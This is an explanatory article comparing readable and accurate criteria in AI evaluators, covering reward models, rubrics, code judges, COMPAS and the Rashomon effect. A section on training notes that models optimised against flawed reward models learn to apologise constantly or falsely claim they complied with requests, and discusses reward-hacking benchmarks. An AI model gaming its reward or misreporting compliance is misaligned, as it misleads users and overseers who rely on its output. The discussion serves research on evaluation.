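# Legibility versus accuracy in the criteria AI evaluators use

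## What AI evaluators are and where their criteria come from

An AI evaluator is a model or program that scores or ranks answers or people in place of a human assessor. Developers of language models, the systems behind chatbots, use evaluators to compare models, filter training data and supply rewards during training. An evaluator that supplies rewards is called a reward model. The model in training produces an answer, the reward model scores it, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Schools, employers and lenders use evaluators to assess people. Every evaluator has criteria, properties that raise or lower the score, whether or not anyone has written them down.

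People delegate evaluation to AI mainly to save money and time. Human judgment is still the reference standard for work with no single right answer, but *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) points out that it is expensive and slow, and that human graders disagree with one another. Older automatic measures, such as counting the words that a translation shares with a reference translation, are cheap and repeatable but work poorly on open-ended writing. A language model can read an instruction and an answer and quickly score almost any text, with near-human quality on many open-ended tasks.

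Texas's education agency has used an automated engine since December 2023 to score written answers in the state's STAAR exams, with people reviewing a quarter of the scores. *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (Menchaca, 2026) reports the agency's estimate that scoring by hand would take four to five times as many human scorers and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year. Schools' requests to rescore reading answers rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 21,620 in spring 2025 and 64,489 in spring 2026. In the latest round, human reviewers raised more than 13,300 scores. Computers had assigned 58% of the raised scores and people the rest, but this is poor evidence of whether computers or people err more, because schools chose which answers to send back.

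More than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring, according to surveys cited in Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The plaintiffs in that case allege that Workday's software, which screens applicants for other companies, rejects people based on signs such as employment gaps, which can be a proxy for illness or disability. Workday denies this and says its technology looks only at job qualifications. The US Government Accountability Office's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that lenders use models to predict creditworthiness from credit reports, transaction histories and sometimes rent and utility payments. An employment gap and an unpaid electricity bill are both criteria in the sense used here, and the applicant may never learn that either one counted.

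### Three places where criteria can sit

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to explain to a child, in at most thirty words, why the sky is blue. The chatbot answers, "Air scatters blue light from the sun more strongly than red light, so blue light reaches our eyes from every part of the sky." Another answer is that the sky reflects the colour of the sea. People who know the physics will prefer the scattering answer, and an evaluator should too.

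An evaluator's criteria may be stored in the weights of a neural network, the millions or billions of numbers that training sets. The usual design is a language model with an extra output component that returns a single number. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) calls this a scalar reward model. Given the request and an answer, it might return 1.8 for the scattering answer and 0.6 for the sea answer. The difference may come from correctness, length, tone, or the presence of the word "scatters". Because the model outputs only the number, a reader can't tell which.

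A rubric puts the criteria in words instead, and a language model applies them. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, describe open-source software that asks the judging model about each criterion in a separate call, so that a good impression on one point does not leak into the others. Criteria can be yes-or-no questions, graded levels or unordered categories, and each has a weight, which may be negative. A rubric for the sky question could look like this:

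| Criterion | Weight | Scattering answer | Sea answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attributes the colour to air scattering blue light more than red | 3 | met | not met |
| Mentions that sunlight is a mixture of colours | 1 | not met | not met |
| Has at most thirty words | 1 | met | met |
| Gives a false cause | −2 | not met | met |

The software adds up the weights of the criteria that an answer meets, divides by the sum of the positive weights, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. The scattering answer gets 4/5, or 0.8. The sea answer gets −1/5, which is raised to 0.

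Experts can write an evaluator's rubric, but that is slow, and much recent work has a language model write it instead. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, give a model pairs of answers, along with people's choices between them, and have it propose criteria that would explain the choices. Liu and Wang (2026), in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*, object that criteria obtained this way are biased toward whatever happened to distinguish the answers shown, and may omit a requirement that both answers met or both failed. Their system writes the rubric from the request alone, before it receives any answers.

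Finally, an evaluator's criteria can be written as program code. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) prompted a language model to write 80 Python functions, each of which takes a request and an answer and returns a score. They guided it with ten rubrics chosen because code can express them, kept the functions that did best on a small validation set, and combined their votes. The language model isn't used after the functions are written, and they run on an ordinary computer. Writing them cost about $7, compared with an estimated $364 to have GPT-4 label the same 20,000 pairs of answers. *Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (2026) applies the idea to search engines. A language model writes several grading programs for each search topic, and their grades are averaged to rate how relevant a document is.

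For the sky question, a very simple program might give one point for thirty words or fewer and two points for containing both "scatter" and "blue". The scattering answer has 24 words and gets all three points; the sea answer gets one. Anyone who reads Python can see why, and can also see that the false answer "air scatters red light more strongly than blue" would get three points too. Real programs use subtler features, such as how much the vocabulary changes from one part of an answer to the next, but they are still limited to what code can compute.

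In practice, evaluators mix these forms. Liu and Wang's judge applies a written rubric but runs a short program whenever a criterion requires counting, because language models that only read an answer are unreliable on things like word limits. In Huang and colleagues' hybrid version, programs handle the clear cases, and a language model judges those where the programs give conflicting or low-confidence results.

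### How reward models learn, and how evaluators are compared

Reward models get their criteria from pairs. For each request, people (or, increasingly, another language model) mark the better of two answers. The Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, connects those choices to scores. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same request, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

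The scattering answer scores 1.8 and the sea answer 0.6, a gap of 1.2. Since exp(−1.2) is about 0.30, the probability that a person prefers the scattering answer is 1/1.30, or about 77%. Equal scores would give 50%, and a gap of 3 would give 95%. Training adjusts the weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the formulation used in *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), the loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice. Here the loss is 0.26. If the model had scored the answers the other way round, the loss would have been 1.46, and the correction to the gap would have been more than three times as strong.

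Only the gap enters the formula. Adding 10 to both scores changes nothing, so a score of 1.8 has no meaning by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) concludes that developers should not read a reward model's raw score as an absolute measure of worth, and should test the model on pairs held out from training, along with its calibration and its effect on the models it trains. The held-out test gives preference accuracy, the share of pairs in which the evaluator prefers the answer that people preferred:

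preference accuracy = (number of pairs where s(preferred) > s(rejected)) / (number of pairs)

Here s is the evaluator's score, whichever of the three forms the evaluator takes. The measure is convenient because it puts a neural network, a rubric and a Python function on one scale. For example, Huang and colleagues' programs average 78.1% over five datasets, compared with 85.7% for the strongest language model they tried, GPT-5 with extended reasoning.

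Such accuracy figures need careful comparison, partly because papers treat ties differently. Liu and Wang count a tie as an error, while Huang and colleagues assign a random label where their programs abstain, so an evaluator that could not decide on a tenth of the pairs would score about five points lower under Liu and Wang's rule. Guessing gets 50% on pairs but 25% on Malik and colleagues' benchmark, which asks for the one right answer among four. For most of its questions, the benchmark's builders also selected answers as correct or incorrect, because they consider people's preferences too subjective a target. "Accuracy" can therefore mean agreement with people or agreement with the truth.

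Using a single score for each answer also limits how well an evaluator can match people's preferences, however good the evaluator is. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) says that the assumptions behind the Bradley–Terry model often fail. These include that preferences are transitive, that a single number determines them, and that annotators do not differ systematically. If people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which can easily happen when different people judge the pairs, no set of single scores can match more than two of the three preferences. A rubric or program that scores each answer separately has the same limit.

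### Three things that "legible" can mean

A person who asks for a legible evaluator may want one of three things: criteria that people can read, a verdict that follows from the criteria (called adherence), or a verdict that people can check without the criteria by examining the answer itself. The third requires the answer to be legible. Any one of these can hold while the other two fail.

An AI evaluator can have readable criteria, a verdict that follows from its criteria, or a verdict that can be checked independently, and it can have any one of these without the other two. For example, a judge might compare two letters of condolence under a plain rubric (names the dead person, avoids stock phrases) but always pick the longer letter. Its criteria are readable, but the verdict does not follow from them, and no outside test settles which letter is better. A formula could instead score the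 letters by adding up 4,000 learned features, none of which corresponds to anything a person could name. Its verdict follows exactly from its criteria, but nobody can read them, and the verdict is no easier to check. Finally, a language model might mark the calculation 17 × 23 = 391 under a machine-written rubric of meaningless strings, but disregard the strings and pass the answer for its neat layout. The criteria are unreadable and had no influence, but anyone can confirm the verdict by doing the multiplication.

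The three forms of evaluator differ in how readable their criteria are and how closely their verdicts follow those criteria, though none makes the answer itself easier to check. A reward model follows its criteria perfectly in a trivial sense, since its score is whatever its weights compute, but people cannot read the weights. A rubric is readable, but the language model that applies it may not follow it. Asking that model for its reasons is of limited help. Rao and Callison-Burch require an explanation with every verdict, but they describe such explanations as rationalizations after the fact. Code does best on both counts, at least for programmers, though Huang and colleagues' hybrid loses some of this advantage whenever it passes a hard case to a language model.

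Official definitions of explainability tend to cover both whether an AI system's criteria are readable and whether the system follows them. GAO, for example, defines explainability as the ability to understand "how and why" an AI system produces its decisions. A readable rubric meets only part of that definition, because it doesn't show an auditor whether the system adheres to it. GAO also reports regulators' concern that a lack of explainability may inhibit independent review and audit.

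### Why accuracy and legibility can conflict

A search for the most accurate criteria does not favour criteria that people understand. Xie and colleagues, for example, explicitly define their objective as finding, from a pool of candidates, the set of criteria under which the judge gets the most preference pairs right. They approximate this by keeping each criterion that recovers the human choice in the pair it came from, then dropping near-duplicates. The criteria are sentences, so people can read them, but the objective does not measure whether a person would understand why a criterion matters or accept it as a reason.

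Suppose we test two criteria on 1,000 pairs of science explanations. "Gives the correct cause" matches the preferred answer in 740 pairs, and "contains at least two commas and no question" matches it in 760. A search for the single most accurate criterion would keep the one about commas. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the evaluator is for and whether the criterion still predicts preferences on later answers.

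Legibility and accuracy need not conflict. The preferences come from people, who can often state their reasons, and one of those reasons may well be the most accurate criterion. Experiments are needed to show how often legible and accurate criteria coincide. They diverged in at least one experiment, in which Liu and Wang trained a rubric generator (a model that writes a rubric for each request) by rewarding accuracy. Accuracy rose, but the rubrics moved further from those that experts write.

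There are four main positions on what to do when legibility and accuracy conflict. The first is to choose whatever criteria best predict the right verdict, readable or not, and to judge the evaluator by its results. The second is to insist on criteria that people can read and correct, and to accept some loss of accuracy if necessary. The third is to demand legibility from the system being evaluated instead of the evaluator, and to train that system, for example through prover–verifier games, to give answers that a weaker checker can verify. The fourth is that people who receive scores, such as applicants or borrowers, have a right to the reasons for a decision even where an unexplained score would have been more accurate.

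## The case for choosing criteria by accuracy alone

People who would choose an evaluator's criteria by accuracy alone think that only tests on held-out cases justify relying on an evaluator. They don't object to explanations, but they argue that rejecting the more accurate of two evaluators because nobody can read its criteria means accepting more wrong verdicts, each of which may deny someone a grade, a job or a loan.

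### Accuracy first, then understanding

The statistician Leo Breiman made the classic case for this view in *Statistical Modeling* (2001). Most statisticians at the time assumed that a simple equation had produced their data and drew their conclusions from its coefficients. Breiman objected that such conclusions are about the equation and may be wrong about the world if the equation fits it badly. He wanted statisticians to judge a model by how well it predicted held-out cases, regardless of how it worked.

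One of Breiman's examples compares decision trees with random forests. A decision tree is a flowchart of questions that a person can follow. A random forest combines the votes of many such trees, each grown with some randomness. Breiman graded trees A+ for interpretability and B for prediction, and forests F for interpretability and A+ for prediction. In a test of recognising letters, a single tree got 12.4% of cases wrong and a forest 3.4%. The gap was much smaller for predicting diabetes, 25.3% against 24.2%, so the accuracy lost by choosing the readable model depends on the problem. His advice was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why".

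Breiman also argued that a readable model can mislead people about which variables matter. His example used the records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom had died, with 19 variables for each. Logistic regression, a standard method that gives each variable a weight, was wrong about survival in 17.4% of held-out cases, and a random forest in 12.3%. The regression's weights suggested that variables 7 and 11 mattered most, but a regression on those two alone was wrong 22.9% of the time, worse than predicting that everyone survives (20.6%). To find out which variables the forest relied on, Breiman shuffled the values of one variable at a time among held-out patients and recorded how much the error rose. Variables 12 and 17 appeared to matter most, and a forest given either one alone was wrong only 14.3% of the time.

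The statistician Bradley Efron, in a comment printed with the paper, objected that "prediction by itself is only occasionally sufficient", because most statistical surveys aim to identify causes. Breiman answered that the more accurately a model predicts, the more people can trust the variables it identifies as important. The hepatitis data support him, but they are only one small example.

### Trusting what works

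Medicine provides a precedent. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without understanding how it works, and they have long used lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism remains uncertain. They were right to, because the drugs helped. Convincing explanations, on the other hand, have sometimes misled doctors. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations for breast cancer on the theory that removing more tissue would make the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials showed that it did not.

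Defenders of opaque models in medicine conclude that careful testing is a better basis for trust than a plausible account of how something works. They add that an experienced doctor's judgment is also opaque, because it rests on associations the doctor cannot fully state. *Trust in AI* (2022) makes the same point about other kinds of expertise: people who bet on chess experts rely on their past results, without following explanations that only another expert would understand.

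Regulators approve a drug for particular uses, however, and an accurate model can likewise be dangerous outside the use it was tested for. Rich Caruana and colleagues described a neural network that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. The prediction was correct because hospitals usually sent such patients straight to intensive care, but a hospital that used the network to decide who needed intensive care would have endangered them. Defenders of accuracy reply that the mistake would be using a prediction about patients under normal care to decide what care to give. They would approve each model only for tasks on which it has passed tests, compare it with the best alternative in trials, and keep checking it afterwards. Critics answer that patients benefit only if doctors interpret a model's output correctly and act on it, so a less accurate model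 that doctors understand may produce better health. Trials that measure patients' health instead of the model's accuracy could settle that question case by case.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan argues in *Against Interpretability* (2020) that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms. She also argues that people usually want it for the sake of something else, such as justification or non-discrimination, which they should pursue directly. For example, an employer who worries that a screening system discriminates by sex can submit the same applications under men's and women's names and compare the scores, without reading the system's weights.

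Krishnan also distinguishes the cause of a verdict from its justification. According to Pedeferri's (2021) summary, also titled *Against Interpretability*, she compares a causal account of a neural network to a person who, when asked to defend an answer, describes how their neurons are firing. She grants that she has not made a decisive case for abandoning the concept of interpretability. Her argument is weakest where the goal is to give someone a reason they can understand, as when a rejected applicant wants to know what to change.

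### What a list of criteria leaves out

For evaluators, the argument is that people can often recognise quality without being able to define it. An editor may see at once which of two condolence letters is better, then struggle to explain why. A reward model trained on thousands of such choices can learn patterns that nobody has put into words, while a rubric can use only what its writer managed to state. Context adds to the difficulty, because a joke can improve one speech and ruin another, depending on the joke, the audience and the occasion, and a rubric that covered every such case would be too long to read.

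There is a simple mathematical reason why a readability requirement cannot raise the best achievable accuracy. Readable sets of criteria are a subset of all possible sets, so

best accuracy among all criteria ≥ best accuracy among readable criteria

The best readable criteria may be as accurate as the best criteria of any kind. Even if they aren't, a developer may not find the best criteria. With little data, a search among all possible criteria may settle on one that fits the training pairs by luck, and restricting the search to sensible, readable criteria may then improve the result. GPT-5 beat the Python programs that Huang and colleagues tested by 7.6 points, as a defender of accuracy would expect. But GPT-5 is a very large model and the programs are short, so the gap doesn't show how much of the loss comes from readability.

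### Auditing an evaluator that nobody can read

An auditor who accepts this position would first run held-out tests, with separate results for different kinds of answers and people. The auditor would then look for failures deliberately. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends tracking disagreements among evaluators and examining answers that get an unusually high reward but do poorly on independent checks. Finally, the auditor would use explanations to find out why a failure happened and where to look for others.

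In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to explain a reward model's scores. Given two scored answers to the same request, the explainer proposes behaviours that may have earned one of them the higher score. Another language model then adds the proposed behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removes it from the higher-scoring one, changing as little else as possible, and the reward model scores both edited versions. Suppose a user asks why the sky is blue, and an answer about scattering scores 1.8 while an answer that the sky reflects the sea scores 0.6. If the explainer proposes that the reward model rewards technical vocabulary, adding technical words to the reflection answer should raise its score, and putting the scattering answer in plainer words should lower its score. He and colleagues used the test results to train the explainer to favour proposals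 for which both scores change as predicted.

On three reward models, 38% to 48% of the trained explainer's proposals passed both tests, compared with 35% to 38% for GPT-4o without this training. In 82% to 92% of cases, however, the trained explainer's proposals correctly indicated which answer the reward model preferred. An explanation can therefore fit a verdict even when changing the behaviour it names does not move the score as expected. Clumsy edits may also have caused some of the failures.

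The tool did find likely faults. From 50 pairs of answers scored by a reward model called RM-Mistral-7B, He and colleagues identified six suspect preferences:

- padding
- polished wording
- repetition of details that the user had supplied
- mention of neighbouring topics
- emphatic phrasing
- precise-looking statements of uncertainty

They then took pairs of answers that people had judged, added one of these features to the worse answer, and trained the reward model to keep preferring the better one. Its score on RewardHackBench, which tests resistance to such tricks, rose from 70.2 to 78.7. An equal amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 76.2, so targeting the faults added only 2.5 points. Targeting mattered more on JudgeBiasBench, a test of bias, where it raised the score from 69.0 to 74.5 and ordinary data raised it to 70.1.

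Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, presents software that traces the score inside the network. In the reward models he studied, text passes through 32 layers. Each layer has two components, called attention and MLP, and each component adds its output to a running list of numbers. At the end, the model multiplies this list by fixed weights to get the score. The final list is a sum, so the score is one too:

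score = w·h₀ + Σ (w·aₗ + w·mₗ) + b

Here w is the set of final weights, h₀ is the list before the first layer, aₗ and mₗ are what the two components of layer l add, and b is a constant. If the terms for a score of 1.8 were 0.3, 0.4 and 1.1, the component that contributed 1.1 could look like the main reason for the score.

Nadaf tested that reading by replacing one component's output for the preferred answer with its output for the rejected answer, rerunning the rest of the network, and measuring how far the score moved. For one pair of answers about helpfulness, the MLP in the last layer made the largest contribution, 5.60 points, but replacing its output had almost no effect. Replacing the output of the first layer's MLP moved the score by 30.31 points. Nadaf explains that other parts of the network can make up for a missing late component, but nothing later can repair damage to the first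 layers. Across all 64 components, the correlation between the ranking by contribution and the ranking by effect of replacement averaged −0.26 in one reward model and −0.03 in the other, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

These averages come from only three pairs of answers per model. Intervening on every component takes about 30 minutes per pair, so 3,000 pairs would take one processor two months. Even a reliable map of this kind would be similar to what Krishnan compares to a report on firing neurons. It wouldn't tell an auditor whether the model scores well for a good reason.

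The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin objects to explanations produced after the fact because they can misdescribe the model, and both tools provide evidence that they can. Someone who puts accuracy first can accept this, treat each explanation as a hypothesis, and keep it only if it passes a test by intervention.

### What random tests miss

Testing has a limit that is easy to calculate. Suppose an evaluator makes a serious error in 1 of 10,000 cases, and an auditor tests 3,000 cases drawn at random. Each test has a 0.9999 chance of missing the fault, so the chance of seeing it at least once is

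1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

The auditor will probably miss the fault. A 95% chance of seeing it would take about 30,000 tests. If an employer then uses the evaluator on a million job applications, the fault will affect about 100 people.

Seeing a fault once may not be enough to recognise it. GPT-5 disagreed with the recorded preference in about 14% of Huang and colleagues' pairs. At that rate, 3,000 tests would produce about 430 disagreements. One more, caused by the fault, would be hard to notice and would change the measured accuracy by only about 0.03 of a percentage point.

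An auditor who knows where to look needs far fewer tests. Suppose the fault occurs only in applications with a certain kind of employment gap, which make up 1% of the total, and affects 1 in 100 of those. The overall rate is still 1 in 10,000, but 300 tests of such applications have a 95% chance of revealing the fault. Reading the criteria is one way an auditor might come to suspect these applications, so legibility can be useful even to someone who cares only about accuracy. A complaint from an applicant or a tool like RewardExplainer might raise the same suspicion, however.

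### When training changes the answers

Relying on held-out tests also means assuming that future cases will resemble the tested ones. The statistician D. R. Cox objected in his reply to Breiman that people often need predictions "under quite different conditions from the data", and Breiman agreed. Training with a reward model creates such conditions because it shifts the trained model's answers toward those that score higher. In this respect a reward model is more like an antibiotic than like aspirin, since bacteria evolve resistance and last year's trial may no longer show whether the drug works.

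*From Approximation to Emergence* calls the resulting loss the reward-model generalization gap. It is the reward model's accuracy at predicting preferences on answers like those it learned from, minus its accuracy on answers from the model trained against it. If those accuracies are 85% and 65%, the gap is 20 points. A test set containing only the first kind of answer cannot detect it.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly. This would barely affect its accuracy on a test set with few apologies, but a model trained against it could learn to apologise constantly, just as models can learn to claim that they have complied with a request. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarises work by John Schulman and two colleagues, who found that optimising against an imperfect reward model can eventually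 make answers worse, as measured by a better reward model.

Defenders of accuracy reply that developers can retest the reward model on the new answers and retrain it when it fails. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* proposes updating the reward model continually, using internal information from the model being trained. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* advises checking the trained model with tests that don't depend on the reward model.

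*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports that a reward stayed accurate during training. A judge scored a small language model's answers to questions with known solutions, and the researchers compared the rewards with the answer key for all 25,600 answers in each training run. Over 100 steps, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the model's true accuracy, so the model showed no sign of having learned to inflate its rewards.

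That is good evidence against a common fault but weak evidence against a rare one. The model gave its answers in groups of eight per question, so a run covered at most 3,200 different questions. A fault tied to 1 question in 10,000 would have had at most a 27% chance of appearing, and even if it appeared, the average could have hidden it. The check also depended on an answer key. Condolence letters have none, so each retest of an evaluator that scores them would need new human judgments, and developers use AI evaluators to avoid that expense.

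## The case for criteria people can read

A person who can read an evaluator's criteria can object to them before the evaluator scores anyone. If a rubric for condolence letters gives points for length, anyone who reads it can see the fault and delete the line. To discover that a reward model favours long letters, a developer has to collect human judgments and compare them with the model's scores. Advocates of readable criteria also argue that explaining an opaque model afterwards is a poor substitute for using a readable one, which is often just as accurate.

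### Why an explanation is a poor substitute

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known argument, with decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment in mind. By an explanation, Rudin means a second, simpler model built to reproduce the verdicts of an opaque one. If the explanation gave the same verdict as the opaque model in every case, the developer could discard the opaque model and use the explanation, which people can read. So if the developer still needs the opaque model, the explanation must give a different verdict in some cases, and in those cases it is wrong about the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and its reader usually can't tell which.

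Even perfect agreement between two models would not show that one explains the other, because different calculations can produce the same predictions. Suppose a model predicts rearrest from age and criminal record, both of which are correlated with race in US data. A second model might reproduce most of its predictions using race. The explanation "You are likely to be arrested because you are black" would then fit most of the first model's predictions, even though that model didn't use race to make them.

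Rudin thinks something like this happened with COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a regression to COMPAS scores and concluded that black defendants got higher scores after allowing for criminal history and sex. The regression assumed that age has a straight-line effect, as the developer's documentation states. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, tested that assumption by looking at the lowest score at each age, which should belong to people with no earlier record. If the assumption were right, these scores would form a straight line. Instead they fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33 and by only 0.021 a year after 50. A regression that models age wrongly can attribute part of age's effect to race. Rudin and colleagues could not confirm their reconstruction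 of the formula, because it is secret and they lacked many of the questionnaire answers it uses. It is still unknown whether COMPAS penalises black defendants through other variables, which anyone could have checked if the formula were published.

Rudin's proof does not cover every kind of explanation. "The bank would have approved the loan if you had owed $1,000 less" is a claim about one case. The bank can test it by running the model again, and it can be true without replacing the model. Rudin answers that people often need to combine a score with facts that were not given to the model. COMPAS scores, for example, do not account for the seriousness of the current charge. A judge who doesn't know this may assume that they do, and learning what would have changed one defendant's score will not correct the mistake.

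### Short formulas against experts and COMPAS

The psychologist Robyn Dawes defended very simple formulas in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). He called a weighted sum "improper" if nobody had calculated the best weights for it. In one of his examples, an admissions committee's ratings of psychology graduate students at the University of Oregon had a correlation of only 0.19 with teachers' ratings of the same students some years later, where 1 would be perfect agreement. An equally weighted sum of test scores, undergraduate grades and the quality of the student's college had a correlation of 0.48. Weights fitted to earlier data did worse than equal weights, at 0.38, because fitted weights pick up chance patterns in a small sample.

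The comparison is somewhat unfair to the committee. Only admitted students received later ratings, so the committee's success in turning away weak applicants did not count. But Dawes found the same pattern in other data. He explained that people are good at knowing which facts matter and in which direction, but bad at combining them consistently. He would have experts choose and record the facts, then use a formula to combine them.

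Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, compared a similarly short model with COMPAS. The task was to predict whether defendants in Broward County, Florida, would be arrested again within two years. COMPAS draws on 137 questions, including, according to *Understanding risk with FOTRES?*, whether the defendant's parents were ever in jail and how many friends take illegal drugs. It returns a score from 1 to 10. This is the whole of the competing model:

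1. If the defendant is male and aged 18 to 20, predict rearrest.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant is 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict rearrest.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than three prior offences, predict rearrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no rearrest.

A man of 22 with two prior offences meets the second rule, so the model predicts rearrest. At 30, with the same record, he would reach the last line, and the model would predict no rearrest. Rule lists of this kind were right in 66.5% of held-out cases, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS.

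A computer found the rules by minimising

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

If λ is 0.01, an extra rule has to reduce error by at least one percentage point to be included. The program builds lists one rule at a time. For each unfinished list, it calculates the best result that any completion could achieve, and it drops the list if that result is worse than that of the best complete list so far. When no unfinished lists remain, the program has proved that no other list made from the same candidate conditions does better on the training data. This took minutes on most of the datasets that Angelino and colleagues tried.

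Half a percentage point is too little to show that the rules are better than COMPAS. COMPAS is also a poor example of a complex model, since experts designed it by hand and, as Rudin points out, people could probably follow it if the company published it. The result is therefore stronger evidence against secrecy than against complexity. More relevant to complexity is Angelino and colleagues' finding that their rule lists matched random forests on the same data. *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* also reports similar accuracy across methods in a separate analysis, with 65% for COMPAS, 68% for a logistic regression and 64% for study participants who made their own predictions, so probably nobody can do much better with this kind of information.

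The short list has advantages that its accuracy doesn't reflect. Anyone can see that it predicts rearrest for a man of 19 with no record but not for a woman of 19 with no record, and a court can decide whether that is acceptable. Clerical errors also affect fewer forms. If clerks enter 1% of answers wrongly, a form with 130 answers has a 73% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), while a form with three answers has a 3% chance.

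### Why a simple model may match a complex one

Breiman noticed that very different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned the idea into a definition. If F is the set of all models under consideration, L(f) the loss of model f on the training data (for example, its share of errors), and f* the model with the lowest loss, then

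Rashomon set = all f in F with L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ

The margin θ is the extra loss the user will tolerate. If the best model is wrong in 27% of cases and θ is two percentage points, the set contains every model that is wrong in at most 29% of cases.

Loan data from the credit-scoring company FICO illustrate the effect. Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, trained seven kinds of model to predict default from 23 facts about each borrower. Six of them, including an eight-layer neural network, were right in 72.0% to 73.8% of held-out cases, and a readable model scored highest. The differences were about as large as the variation between test samples. A single decision tree with seven end points, which a program found in eight seconds, also reached about 72%. FICO had supplied the data for a competition to explain opaque models, and the organisers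 had assumed that a readable model could not be accurate enough.

One argument for expecting simple models in the Rashomon set treats them as a random sample of all models, which works only if good models are common enough. If 1% of all models were good and there were 500 simple ones, the chance that none of the simple ones was good would be 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or 0.7%. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the real share of good models is about 10⁻³⁷ percent, even for sets that researchers consider large. At that share, a random sample would need around 10³⁹ models to have a reasonable chance of including a good one, and there are only about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ decision trees of depth four on 20 features.

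The better argument relies on simple models being close to complex ones. Suppose that every good complex model has a simple model within distance δ of it, where distance measures how far their predictions differ, and that a difference of δ can change the loss by at most Kδ. Then the simple model g nearest to f* satisfies

L(g) ≤ L(f*) + Kδ

If Kδ is no more than θ, g is in the Rashomon set. Semenova and colleagues extend this to show why the set's size matters. The set can be filled with non-overlapping balls of radius δ. Each ball contains a simple model close to its centre, so the set contains at least as many simple models as balls.

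The argument assumes most of its conclusion, because if every good model has a simple neighbour, then simple good models exist. The assumption is plausible for data with a few columns but much less so for data with many. One result that Semenova and colleagues collect covers approximating a gradually varying function of d inputs with N flat pieces on a fixed grid. The bound on the error shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), so halving it takes 4 times as many pieces with two inputs and about a million times as many with 20. They acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify in practice, so they suggest comparing several standard methods on the dataset. If the methods do about equally well, the Rashomon set is probably large and a search for a readable model is worth the effort.

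Noise helps explain when this happens. Two defendants with identical records may differ in whether the police arrest them again, and no model can predict the difference from the records. A complex model can fit such chance differences in its training data, but it will then do worse on new cases. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that analysts respond by restricting themselves to simpler models, and that good models make up a larger share of the restricted set. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin concludes that the conflict Breiman saw between accuracy and simplicity mostly disappears for noisy data in tables. She thinks he saw the conflict because he compared random forests with trees grown by a 1984 method, which chooses each question without checking whether another would give a better tree overall. She concedes that complex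 neural networks dominate in vision and language, where the input largely determines the right answer.

Some recent results go against Rudin's claim even on tabular data. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), the opaque model reached an AUC of 0.917 and a readable one 0.900. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.) The paper concludes that its results "lean the other way" but don't settle the question. *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed* (2026) studies systems that send some cases to a readable model and the rest to an opaque one. It reports that accuracy typically falls as the readable model handles more cases. So a readable model is sometimes slightly less accurate, and developers have to measure the difference. One of Rudin's policy proposals would require anyone who introduces an opaque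 model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. Her stronger proposal would forbid opaque models in certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable one performs equally well.

### Finding and removing a bad criterion

The pneumonia model from the previous section shows that reading a model can reveal problems that testing misses. In the 1990s, researchers trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate. Another model consisted of readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers the risk of death. Doctors recognised this as an effect of the intensive care that asthma patients received. The network, trained on the same records, had almost certainly picked up the same pattern, but nobody could read it to find out what else it had learned. The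 researchers recommended a less accurate logistic regression instead.

Rich Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). They used an additive model, which gives each fact about a patient its own term:

risk score = f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart disease) + …

This version of the model also had terms for some pairs of facts. A doctor can look at a graph of each term. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with a similar one for heart disease. A doctor who distrusts the asthma term can set it to zero without changing the others. The model was about as accurate as a random forest.

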